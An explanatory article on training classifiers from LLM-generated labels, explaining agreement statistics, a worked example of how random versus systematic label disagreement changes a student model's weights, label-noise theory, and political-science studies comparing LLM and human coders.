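# Training models on LLM-generated labels instead of human annotations: how label disagreement changes what the model learns

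## Labels, annotators and how their agreement is measured

In machine learning, a label is the category, score or preference that an annotator assigns to an item and that a model learns to predict. Examples are "spam" for an email, "4 out of 5" for an essay, and "the first answer is better" for a pair of chatbot answers. For most of the field's history, the annotators were people: researchers, students, doctors, or crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. In the 2020s, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took over a growing share of the work. An LLM prompted to assign labels is an LLM annotator. Researchers usually call it a judge when it scores or compares another model's outputs.

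LLMs and people sometimes label the same item differently, so a model trained on LLM labels may behave differently from one trained on human labels. The size of this difference depends on how often the two sets of labels disagree and, even more, on which items.

### How a model learns from labels

Consider a small program that reads letters to a city council and decides whether each one is a complaint. Inside it is a large collection of adjustable numbers, the weights, which turn the words of a letter into a probability p that the letter is a complaint. Before training, these probabilities are close to useless. Training compares each of them with the label y, which is 1 for "complaint" and 0 for anything else, and computes a penalty called the loss. A common choice is

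loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the label is "complaint", the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. The training procedure, called supervised learning, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to the next few letters, and usually goes through the whole labelled set several times.

Training doesn't check whether a label is correct. If an annotator labelled an angry letter about missed rubbish collections "not a complaint", a model that gives it a 0.9 probability of being a complaint has a loss of 2.30, and training moves the weights away from the sensible answer. The model can learn an annotator's habits this way.

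### From codebook to student model

Most labelling projects start with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that annotators apply. A codebook on hostility towards immigrants, for instance, has to specify whether criticism of border policy counts as hostile. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) split this judgement into two yes/no questions about each TikTok comment: whether it refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively. A comment was labelled "anti-immigrant" only if both answers were yes. The crowdworkers' instructions and the LLM's prompt contained the same guidelines, word for word.

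*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) describes the rest of the pipeline as a four-step workflow. The researcher first runs the prompt on a small sample that people have already labelled (250 texts in the paper's tests) and rewords it until the LLM's labels match the human ones well enough. The LLM then labels a larger sample, another 1,000 texts in the paper. The researcher trains a student model, typically far smaller than the LLM, on those labels, and finally tests it on human-labelled texts it has never seen (1,000 in the paper). If the student passes, it labels all the remaining texts, which may number in the millions. People still supply labels, but the researcher uses them to check the prompt and the student rather than to train the student.

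People most often cite cost as the reason for using LLM annotators. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 8.3 cents per comment, while labels from GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, cost about a tenth of a cent per comment at late-2025 prices. Neither figure includes the work of writing the guidelines, which was much the same for both. Speed is another reason, because a researcher who finds a flaw in the codebook can correct the prompt and relabel the whole sample, whereas a team of people would have to start again. Using an LLM also spares people from reading thousands of hateful comments.

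Labeling with an LLM does not always save much money, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.36 per example for one of the most expensive commercial models, close to the £0.41 per example that its authors paid crowdworkers for three labels. A model run on the researchers' own machines would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

LLM labels are cheap individually but expensive in bulk, so researchers train a smaller student model on some of them and use it to label the rest. BERT, a popular student, has about 110 million weights, while GPT-4, the LLM that Pangakis and Wolken used, has more than 1.7 trillion by an outside estimate. *LittleLearner* (2026) reports that having an LLM label every page of one large collection of educational web pages would cost about $46 million, so the LLM labeled only a subset, which was then used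 to train classifiers.

### The standard measures

In an invented example, a person and an LLM annotator read the same 100 letters to the council and mark the complaints. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how many letters received each combination of their labels.

| | Person: complaint | Person: not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: complaint | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| LLM: not a complaint | 10 | 45 | 55 |
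| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two annotators give the same label:

agreement rate = (30 + 45) / 100 = 0.75

Part of this agreement would arise even if neither annotator had read a word. The person marks 40% of the letters as complaints and the LLM marks 45%. Two annotators who handed out labels at random, at those rates, would both write "complaint" on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of letters and both write "not a complaint" on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%. Chance alone would therefore give 51% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining 49% the annotators achieved. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

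κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend thinking in terms of disagreement, which is often easier. The person and the LLM disagree on 25% of the letters, about half the 49% expected from random labelling.

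Krippendorff's alpha has disagreement built into its definition:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

To find the expected disagreement, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, puts the labels of all annotators into one pool. The 100 letters carry 200 labels, of which 85 are "complaint" and 115 are "not a complaint". For two annotators and a yes/no label the formula becomes

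α = 1 − (n − 1) · m / (n₁ · n₀)

where n is the number of labels in the pool, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of yeses and noes, and m is the number of items on which the annotators differ. For the letters this gives 1 − (199 × 25) / (85 × 115) = 0.49. Krippendorff's own first example is smaller and rather sobering. Two observers judge ten items and agree on six of them, which may sound passable, but with 6 yeses and 14 noes in the pool alpha is only 1 − (19 × 4) / (6 × 14) = 0.095.

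Kappa and alpha are nearly identical for the council letters, but they diverge when one annotator uses a label much more often than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a useful recent survey of agreement measures, incorrectly calls them equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels. With two annotators, alpha is an older coefficient called Scott's pi plus a correction for small samples. If the person marks 20 letters as complaints and the LLM marks the same 20 and 30 more, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's separate rate of using the label.

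Alpha can also be used more widely, because it works for any number of annotators, for items that some of them skipped, and for scores as well as categories. On a scale from 0 to 5, a researcher can weight each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so that a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between annotators. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) reports that computational linguists tend to accept values above 0.8 as reliable and to tolerate somewhat lower ones in certain circumstances. These cutoffs are conventions, and James reports that critics find fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks.

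Precision, recall and F1 come from a different tradition, in which one set of labels serves as the reference. Taking the person as the reference for the council letters:

precision = share of flagged items that are right = 30 / 45 = 0.67

recall = share of true items that the annotator found = 30 / 40 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is. An annotator that marked all 100 letters as complaints would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.40. Their ordinary average is 0.70, while F1 is 0.57. When several categories matter, researchers often average the F1 scores for each category to get macro-F1. For the letters, F1 is 0.71 on complaints and 0.78 on the rest, so macro-F1 is 0.74.

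"Right" and "true" in these definitions mean only "the same as the reference". If the LLM's labels were the reference and the person's labels were being scored, precision and recall would swap values and F1 would still be 0.71. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 is the same as positive agreement, a measure used in medical research that doesn't assume either observer is correct. Studies that treat their human labels as the truth call them gold labels, but this doesn't change how the scores are calculated.

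### When a category is rare

Now let the category be a threat of legal action, which few letters contain.

| | Person: threat | Person: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: threat | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| LLM: no threat | 5 | 84 | 89 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 88% of the letters, well above the 75% for complaints, but alpha is only 1 − (199 × 12) / (20 × 180) = 0.34, and F1 is 0.40. At least one annotator saw a threat in 16 letters, but both saw one in only four. If they had marked threats about half the time (44 letters marked by both, 44 by neither, and the same 12 disagreements), the agreement rate would still be 88%, but alpha would be 0.76.

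The agreement rate is the average of agreement on the yeses and agreement on the noes, weighted by how common each is. Here the noes make up 90% of all labels and agreement on them is 0.93, while the yeses make up 10% and agreement on them is 0.40. The agreement rate is therefore 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.40 ≈ 0.88, and the low agreement on threats hardly affects it. An annotator that labeled every letter "no threat" would agree with the person 91% of the time, more often than the LLM did, but its alpha would be slightly below zero.

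Chance agreement is high when most items belong to one category. Artstein and Poesio calculate in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that when 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who guess at the right rates will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than guessing. Artstein gives a more extreme example, in which annotators mark the passages in a scientific text that rename a gene. About 200 of the text's roughly 19,000 words belong to such passages. Two annotators could each mark 200 words, with none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

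Some statisticians consider the low values of kappa and alpha in such cases a defect. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, whose chance correction is more stable when some categories are more common than others. For training a model, the low value is probably the more useful warning. Someone building a detector for legal threats needs labels that identify the threats, and 88% agreement is no evidence that the labels do so.

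A low alpha on a rare category is also imprecise. If the LLM had caught one more of the nine threats the person found, alpha would have risen from 0.34 to 0.42, while the agreement rate would have risen by only one percentage point. With 100 items, a difference of that size between two LLMs means very little, which is one reason James and others ask for confidence intervals. A larger sample helps. Including extra positive items also helps, but it makes the category more common, which changes alpha and makes it hard to compare with alphas from elsewhere.

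### Three questions behind one figure

A report that "the LLM reached 75% agreement with human labels" could be evidence about whether the LLM matches one particular person, whether it matches people as well as they match each other, or whether its labels are correct. These are separate questions, and the same figure can be a good result on one and irrelevant to another.

The narrowest question is whether the LLM matches one person. The confusion matrix for the complaints shows that the two differ on a quarter of the letters. That may be all a researcher needs to know to reproduce one specialist's judgements.

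At least one more person has to label the same letters to show whether the LLM agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. If two people working independently from the same codebook agree on 95% of the letters, an LLM that agrees with them on only 75% is labeling differently. If the two people also agree on 75%, the LLM agrees with them as often as another person would. Formal tests for replacing human annotators build on comparisons of this sort. Both figures must measure the same kind of agreement. If three people and an LLM each give the intended label 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, any two of the people will agree on about 75% of items. The majority vote of the three people is right about 94% of the time, because two correct labels outvote a single mistake, and the LLM will agree with that majority on about 81% of items. Comparing this 81% with the 75% agreement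 between people would make the LLM appear better than the people, although it is equally accurate.

Correctness is harder to measure, because it requires something outside the labels. Suppose each letter has one correct label, either complaint or not a complaint. On each of the 25 letters where the person and the LLM differ, one of them must be right, but the confusion matrix does not show which. If they also both mislabel one other letter, the LLM could be right on 95 letters and the person on 78, or the reverse, and the agreement rate would be 75% either way. This example assumes a single correct label, but Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) note in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that the text and the coding rule may allow more than one defensible reading. In that case, a mismatch with a human label is nobody's error, and if anything needs fixing, it is the codebook.

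High agreement does not prove that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Artstein treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. If annotators cannot reproduce each other's labels, there is little reason to trust any of them, but annotators who agree may have learned the same mistake from the same badly written rule. Evidence of correctness has to come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory result, a proof, or an expert who reviews the contested items with more information than the annotators had. For matters of taste or offence, there may be no such evidence, and the spread of human answers may be a better target than any single label.

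### Where the disagreements lie

An overall agreement figure is an average over items, and very different patterns of agreement can produce the same average. Artstein illustrates this with an invented exercise in which two annotators label 200 sentences, half of them questions and half statements. A question such as "Would you like some tea?" may be a request for information or an offer, and a statement may be an assertion or an offer. Alpha is 0.698 across all 200 sentences, which many linguists would consider respectable, but only 0.058 within the questions and 0.187 within the statements. The annotators reliably distinguish questions from statements, which the punctuation already marks. Their agreement on offers, the category the exercise was meant to identify, is close to chance. At least one annotator labels 41 sentences as offers, but both do so for only five.

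Something similar could be true of the council letters. The LLM marked 15 letters as complaints that the person did not. These may be spread across all subjects and writing styles, the result of lapses that could have happened with any letter. This would be random disagreement, which does not depend on the content of the item. Or all 15 could be polite requests for a street repair, which the LLM consistently labels as complaints and the person does not. This would be systematic disagreement, which is concentrated in items of a certain kind, and a student model can learn it as if it were part of the definition of a complaint. The agreement rate (0.75), kappa and alpha (both 0.49) and F1 (0.71) are the same in both cases.

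Artstein advises calculating agreement separately for each homogeneous part of the data as well as for the whole, and James asks researchers to analyse disagreement by category and subgroup. This is sound advice, but it depends on someone suspecting the right subgroup. A researcher who splits the letters by neighbourhood will not notice a disagreement about politeness. A subgroup can also be too small. If only 18 of the 100 letters are polite requests for repairs, an alpha for that group alone would be too unstable to rely on, and reading the 25 contested letters one by one would probably be more informative.

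## Two sets of labels with equal agreement and different learned weights

An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows how random and systematic disagreement affect a student model's weights. A website has 1,000 comments, of which 200 contain a threat and 200 contain profanity. The two occur independently, so 40 comments contain both, 160 only a threat, 160 only profanity, and 640 neither. People label a comment toxic exactly when it contains a threat, regardless of profanity.

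Two LLM annotators label the same comments. The first flips 6.44% of the human labels, regardless of what the comment contains. The second labels 35% of the profanity-only comments toxic and flips 1% of the human labels on the rest.

| Comment contains | Number | Human label | Set 1: chance of "toxic" | Set 2: chance of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and profanity | 40 | toxic | 0.936 | 0.99 |
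| Threat only | 160 | toxic | 0.936 | 0.99 |
| Profanity only | 160 | not toxic | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 640 | not toxic | 0.064 | 0.01 |

Set 2 should also differ from the human labels on 6.44% of the 1,000 comments (0.01 × 840 + 0.35 × 160 = 64.4), so both sets agree with people on about 93.6%. Cohen's kappa is 0.81 for Set 1 and 0.82 for Set 2, and F1 is 0.85 and 0.86. Based on these figures, a researcher would have no reason to prefer the first annotator and might slightly prefer the second.

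### Reading the weights

The student is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that outputs a probability. It has one weight for each feature and one for the combination of the two (an interaction term):

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ · threat + b₂ · profanity + b₃ · threat · profanity

Here "threat" and "profanity" are 1 if the comment contains them and 0 if not, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of "toxic". Because the model has four weights and there are four kinds of comment, it can match every probability in the table exactly, and with enough labels training will produce that match. The weights then follow by subtraction. The weight on profanity, b₂, is the log-odds for profanity-only comments minus the log-odds for comments with neither. Under Set 2 that is ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.62 + 4.60 = 3.98.

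| Weight | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (b₀) | −2.68 | −4.60 |
| Threat (b₁) | 5.35 | 9.19 |
| Profanity (b₂) | 0 | 3.98 |
| Both together (b₃) | 0 | −3.98 |

The first student gives profanity no weight, as people do. In the second, profanity multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about 53 when a comment contains no threat. The interaction weight cancels this effect when there is a threat, because the comment is almost certain to count as toxic anyway. Without the interaction term, the best-fitting weight on profanity is still large, at about 3.9.

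Human labels follow the threat rule without exception, so a student trained on them would keep increasing its weight on threats indefinitely, pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The random flips in Set 1 stop the weight at 5.35, so the student trained on Set 1 uses the right feature but predicts less extreme probabilities.

### Cut-offs, rankings and filters

If the website flags every comment with a probability above 0.5, both students flag the 200 threats and nothing else. They agree with people on all 1,000 comments, even though 6.44% of their training labels were wrong. An accuracy test at this cut-off would not distinguish the two students.

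Suppose the moderators lower the cut-off to 0.3 to avoid missing threats. The first student still flags 200 comments, but the second flags 360 because the profanity-only comments score 0.35. The second student's precision falls to 0.56 and its agreement with people falls to 84%, well below that of the labels it learned from.

The difference between the students can affect filtering even without a fixed score cut-off. Say the website wants to train a chatbot on its comments and first discards the 300 with the highest scores. If it uses the first student's scores, it discards the 200 threats plus 100 of the other 800 comments, which are all tied. If ties are broken at random, about 20 of those 100 will be profane. If it uses the second student's scores, all 100 are profane. Profanity then appears in 20% of the chatbot's training comments with the first student and 9% with the second.

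Even a standard test of rankings can miss this difference. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Both students have an AUC of 1 because they score every threat above every other comment. Their rankings differ only among comments that people consider harmless, and AUC doesn't compare those comments with each other.

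### Random flips and the 50% limit

The theory of learning from wrong labels is much older than LLMs. Let p(x) be the probability that a person labels a comment with features x toxic, and q(x) the probability that the annotator does. If the annotator flips a toxic label with probability ρ₁(x) and a non-toxic one with probability ρ₀(x), then

q(x) = [1 − ρ₁(x)] · p(x) + ρ₀(x) · [1 − p(x)]

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) uses this formula to compare several kinds of label noise. A student with enough labels learns q instead of the p that the researcher wants.

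In symmetric label noise, both flip rates equal the same constant τ for every item. The formula then reduces to

q(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2τ) · [p(x) − 0.5]

Each probability's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the same factor, and no probability crosses 0.5 as long as τ is below 0.5. In Set 1 the factor is 0.87, so a probability of 1 becomes 0.936.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved the original theorem for this case. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which are a share τ of the total. A rule that is wrong on a share d of items disagrees with d(1 − τ) + (1 − d)τ = τ + d(1 − 2τ) of the labels, which is more than τ when τ is below 0.5. With enough examples, the learner therefore picks the correct rule or one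 very close to it. At τ = 0.5 the gap disappears and the labels carry no information. Just below 0.5, learning is possible but takes many examples. The number in their bound grows with 1/(1 − 2τ)², so going from 35% flipped labels to 45% multiplies it by nine.

This tolerance depends on the flips being random. Angluin and Laird contrast it with Kearns and Li's 1987 result that no learner can guarantee an error rate of 5% or less if an adversary chooses 5% of the examples and their labels.

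### Flips that depend on the class

In class-dependent noise, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are constants but differ from each other. An LLM annotator that is reluctant to call anything toxic might miss 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flag only 2% of the others. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed that the best classifier for such labels still uses the true probability p(x), but with a different threshold:

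p(x) > (0.5 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

For the reluctant annotator, the threshold is 0.48 / 0.58 = 0.83, so a comment that 80% of people would call toxic counts as harmless. This shift would change nothing in the worked example, where people agree about every comment and p is always 0 or 1. It affects comments that people disagree about, or whose features leave the answer uncertain.

If the two flip rates are known, the student can be corrected by changing the cut-off on its output. Natarajan and colleagues show that the cut-off should be (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2, which is 0.31 here instead of 0.5. No other correction is needed because q increases linearly with p, so the comments stay in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) likewise notes that a good scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels and that the only difficulty is finding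 the threshold. A modest sample of human labels may be enough to find it.

### Flips that depend on the features

Set 2 has feature-dependent noise, meaning that the flip rate f(x) varies with the item's content. Menon and colleagues proved that this noise also leaves decisions at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, provided f(x) is below 0.5 for every item. The shrinking factor 1 − 2f(x) differs from item to item but stays positive, so no probability crosses 0.5.

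At any other cut-off the guarantee fails. To reproduce the decision p(x) > t, the student's output has to exceed

t + f(x) · (1 − 2t)

For t = 0.3 in Set 2, the cut-off is 0.44 for profanity-only comments and 0.304 for all others. No single cut-off is right for every comment, and setting the cut-offs correctly requires knowing where the annotator makes mistakes.

Rankings fail for the same reason. Suppose 10% of people would call a profane comment toxic and 20% would call a clean-worded one toxic. With flip rates of 35% and 1%, the student scores them 0.38 and 0.21, which reverses their order. Menon and colleagues found that rankings are preserved if, roughly, flips are most common on the items that are hardest to label. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, but it poorly describes an annotator that is consistently biased against swearing.

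The 50% limit applies to each kind of item separately, and an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether any kind exceeds it. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives the general condition for flips that depend on both features and class. For items on which people are unanimous, the condition is a flip rate below one half. Suppose that half of the 160 profanity-only comments swear at another user and that all 56 flips fall on those 80. Agreement and kappa are the same as for Set 2, but the flip rate for comments that swear at someone is now 70%. A student that can detect this feature will flag all 80 at a cut-off of 0.5.

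Real LLM annotators have such tendencies. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared LLM labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The word itself seems to be a large part of the cause, because replacing "you" with "they" in non-toxic comments with three such words lowered Haiku's flag rate by 13 percentage points.

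Yue and Vance did not train a student on these labels, and 51% is an average over very different comments, so a student might not flag every harmless comment with four "you"s. But the labels show the same pattern as Set 2, and Yue and Vance also prove that agreement can't rule it out. Under the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of replies in a thread. If an annotator has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many comments as the crowd, the estimate from its labels could be anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65.

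In the worked example, 20% of comments are toxic by the human labels, whether or not they contain profanity. By Set 1, the figure is 24% in both groups. By Set 2, it is 48% for profane comments and 21% for the rest, so a researcher using Set 2 would find a strong link between profanity and toxicity that is absent from the human labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased in this way even when accuracy and agreement are high, a problem that also affects regression coefficients.

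### What the theorems assume

The guarantees about 0.5 decisions assume that the student has unlimited labels, can represent the true pattern, and is used on the same mix of items it was trained on.

The first of these assumptions matters most for systematic disagreement. If only 125 comments are labelled, about 20 of them contain profanity alone. The second annotator has a 5% chance of labelling more than half of those 20 toxic, and if that happens, the student flags such comments at a threshold of 0.5. The chance is practically zero with the first annotator.

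Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran an experiment close to the constructed example. Their student model reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 messages written and labelled by an LLM, then corrupted some of the labels and tested it on 1,065 clean ones. Without corruption, it was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 20% of the labels with random other options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points when the replacement was the option most easily confused with the right one.

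With unlimited data, both kinds of corruption should have been harmless for messages with one clearly right option, since 80% of the labels were still correct. The losses probably occurred because 2,818 examples were too few. Confusable errors all favor the same wrong option, so they take more examples to overcome than random errors, which are spread over many. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment used no human labels. The researchers also used the test items to work out which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the gap. A run with 10% random errors showed no detectable loss, though a loss of up to 1.7 points could not be ruled out.

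Random errors also made the student less confident, as the formula for symmetric noise predicts. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy, but with 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below. Part of this effect may come from the training procedure, which adjusted the student's confidence using some of the corrupted labels.

The assumption about what the student can represent matters even when label flips are symmetric. Logistic regression and most neural networks train on the log loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) points out that this loss does not guarantee tolerance of symmetric flips when the choice of models is restricted. Cannings and colleagues give an example with linear discriminant analysis, which assumes each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. With nine items of one class for every item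 of the other and 30% random flips, its error rate stayed above the best possible 7.0% however much data it received. The logistic model in the worked example avoids this problem because its four weights can match any four probabilities.

### Why more LLM labels stop helping

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a student's expected error into two parts. Write P for the probabilities of the human labels, P_S for those of the LLM's labels (S for synthetic), and P̂ for those the student has learned. Then

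expected error = E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only if the two are the same. For a given text, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum over the possible labels of P · ln(P/Q), and the formula averages this over all texts. E is the average over the samples of LLM labels the student might have received. The relation is approximate because an exact version would weight the last term by the human probabilities instead of the LLM's.

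The second term is estimation error, which shrinks as the student gets more labels. For a model with k weights and n labels, a standard large-sample approximation of this error is k/(2n). For the four-weight model, that is about 0.002 with 1,000 labels and 0.0002 with 10,000. The first term does not depend on n. It is 0.067 for Set 1 and 0.077 for Set 2, so after 1,000 labels almost all of the error comes from the annotator. Lu and Smith use this split to explain why small RoBERTa classifiers trained on LLM labels stopped improving early.

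They attribute the first term to the LLM's systematic biases, but random flips also contribute to it, and in the example its total is nearly the same for both sets. A researcher could reduce it in different ways, depending on the set. In Set 1, the error is spread evenly over all comments, and a researcher who knows the flip rate can undo it by stretching the student's probabilities back out from 0.5. In Set 2, 89% of the error comes from the 160 profanity-only comments. Having people relabel those comments would remove nearly all of that share, whereas another 100,000 labels from the same LLM would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.35.

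## Political-science coding: whether LLMs agree with people as well as people agree with each other

Political scientists turn speeches, manifestos and news reports into data by coding them, or giving each text a label from a codebook. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested ChatGPT on labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles for features such as relevance, topic and stance. Judged against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent.

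The finding is now mostly of historical interest, because that version of ChatGPT is long obsolete and crowdworkers are a modest standard to beat. The study also treated the trained annotators' labels as correct, so it could not show whether ChatGPT differed from those annotators more than they differed from each other.

### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether LLMs agree with people as well as people agree with each other. They picked one yes/no concept from each of 14 published political-science studies, such as negative campaigning in messages from a laboratory election, or fiscal policy in the conditions attached to World Bank loans. For each study, they drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook based on the published article. Three political-science PhD students and 13 LLMs then each labelled every text. The students worked separately and did not discuss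 hard cases. The LLMs ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model released in 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The students often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha among them ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, which is slightly worse than chance. The researchers therefore reported the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 separately from the seven with a lower alpha.

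| | Alpha above 0.4 | Alpha below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between an LLM and a person (all models but Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| LLM's agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| LLM's agreement with one person when the other two differ | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among LLMs when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
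| Disagreement among LLMs when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

On the more reliable tasks, the better models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the less reliable tasks, the models appear to have agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but part of that lead probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the students' alpha on the same 100 texts, so the less reliable group includes tasks on which the students happened to agree unusually badly. The sorting also makes the students' agreement look better than it really is on the more reliable tasks.

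GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks and was also one of the models tested, which might have favoured LLMs. The researchers checked this by repeating the exercise with the original codebooks of three other studies. On a task that involved sorting sentences from British manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, alpha among the six original coders was 0.45. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with those coders.

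### Texts that divide people and models alike

Nakamura and colleagues argue that most of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague coding rules. To test this, they set one student aside at a time and called a text clear if the other two gave it the same label. They then compared each LLM's labels with that student's. In the more reliable tasks, agreement was 89% on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones.

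That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. When two students differ about a text, the third student's label is harder for anyone to predict, so agreement would fall even for an annotator that never made a mistake. It is more useful to compare agreement on the clear texts alone. The students' pairwise agreement rates imply that the third student gave the same label as the other two on about 92% of clear texts in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the less reliable ones. The LLMs averaged 89% and 81%.

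Disagreement among the LLMs themselves is better evidence, because it can be calculated without human labels. If a share p of the 13 models answers yes, the measure is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. One dissenting model gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. The averages in the table are therefore roughly equivalent to one dissenting model on every second text when the students were unanimous, and nearly two on every text when the students were split.

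Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the LLMs. For two of the studies, the researchers gave five political scientists who work on the subject the texts on which the LLMs agreed most and least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts with the most LLM agreement and 60% on those with the least. Their agreement with the LLMs fell from 90% to 56%. These figures are rough because they come from only 40 texts.

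If vague rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. One of the least reliable tasks asked whether advice given to US presidents during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's domestic politics. The researchers rewrote its codebook to add clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the students and several LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64. The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

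The students had written the new codebook and were labelling the same texts a second time, so their improvement may partly reflect a shared understanding that they didn't write down. This can't explain the LLMs' improvement, because the LLMs had only the written codebook. Crowdworkers who saw the new codebook also agreed with each other more than those who saw the old one (an alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.05), although their agreement with the students hardly changed.

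Each of the 165 crowdworkers labelled 20 texts from one study, half of them texts on which the LLMs had disagreed most. On the same texts, the crowdworkers' alpha with the students was on average 0.13 lower than the LLMs'. Political knowledge, education and time spent on the task did not reliably predict which crowdworkers agreed with the students. Gilardi and colleagues' ranking of ChatGPT above crowdworkers thus also holds for newer models when nobody's labels are treated as the truth.

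### Reporting a range instead of a single share

Some texts remain ambiguous under any reasonable codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show how far a result could move if every ambiguous text were labelled one way or the other. Suppose a researcher wants the share of N texts that deserve a yes. Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i received a yes and 0 otherwise, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. Then

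lower bound = (1/N) · Σ (1 − Aᵢ) · Yᵢ

upper bound = (1/N) · Σ [(1 − Aᵢ) · Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

The lower bound treats every ambiguous text as a no and the upper bound treats every one as a yes, so the range is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts. If 12 of 100 speeches are ambiguous and 30 of the other 88 received a yes, the share of yes labels lies between 30% and 42%.

Judging the ambiguity of every text by hand would defeat the purpose of using LLMs. The researchers instead estimate how many texts are ambiguous from disagreement among several LLMs, then correct the estimate using a random sample that people review. Suppose the LLMs disagree enough to mark 15% of a large collection as ambiguous. In a random sample of 200 texts, they mark 30 as ambiguous, but the reviewers judge only 24 to be ambiguous. The LLM estimate for the sample is 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected share for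 the whole collection is 12%.

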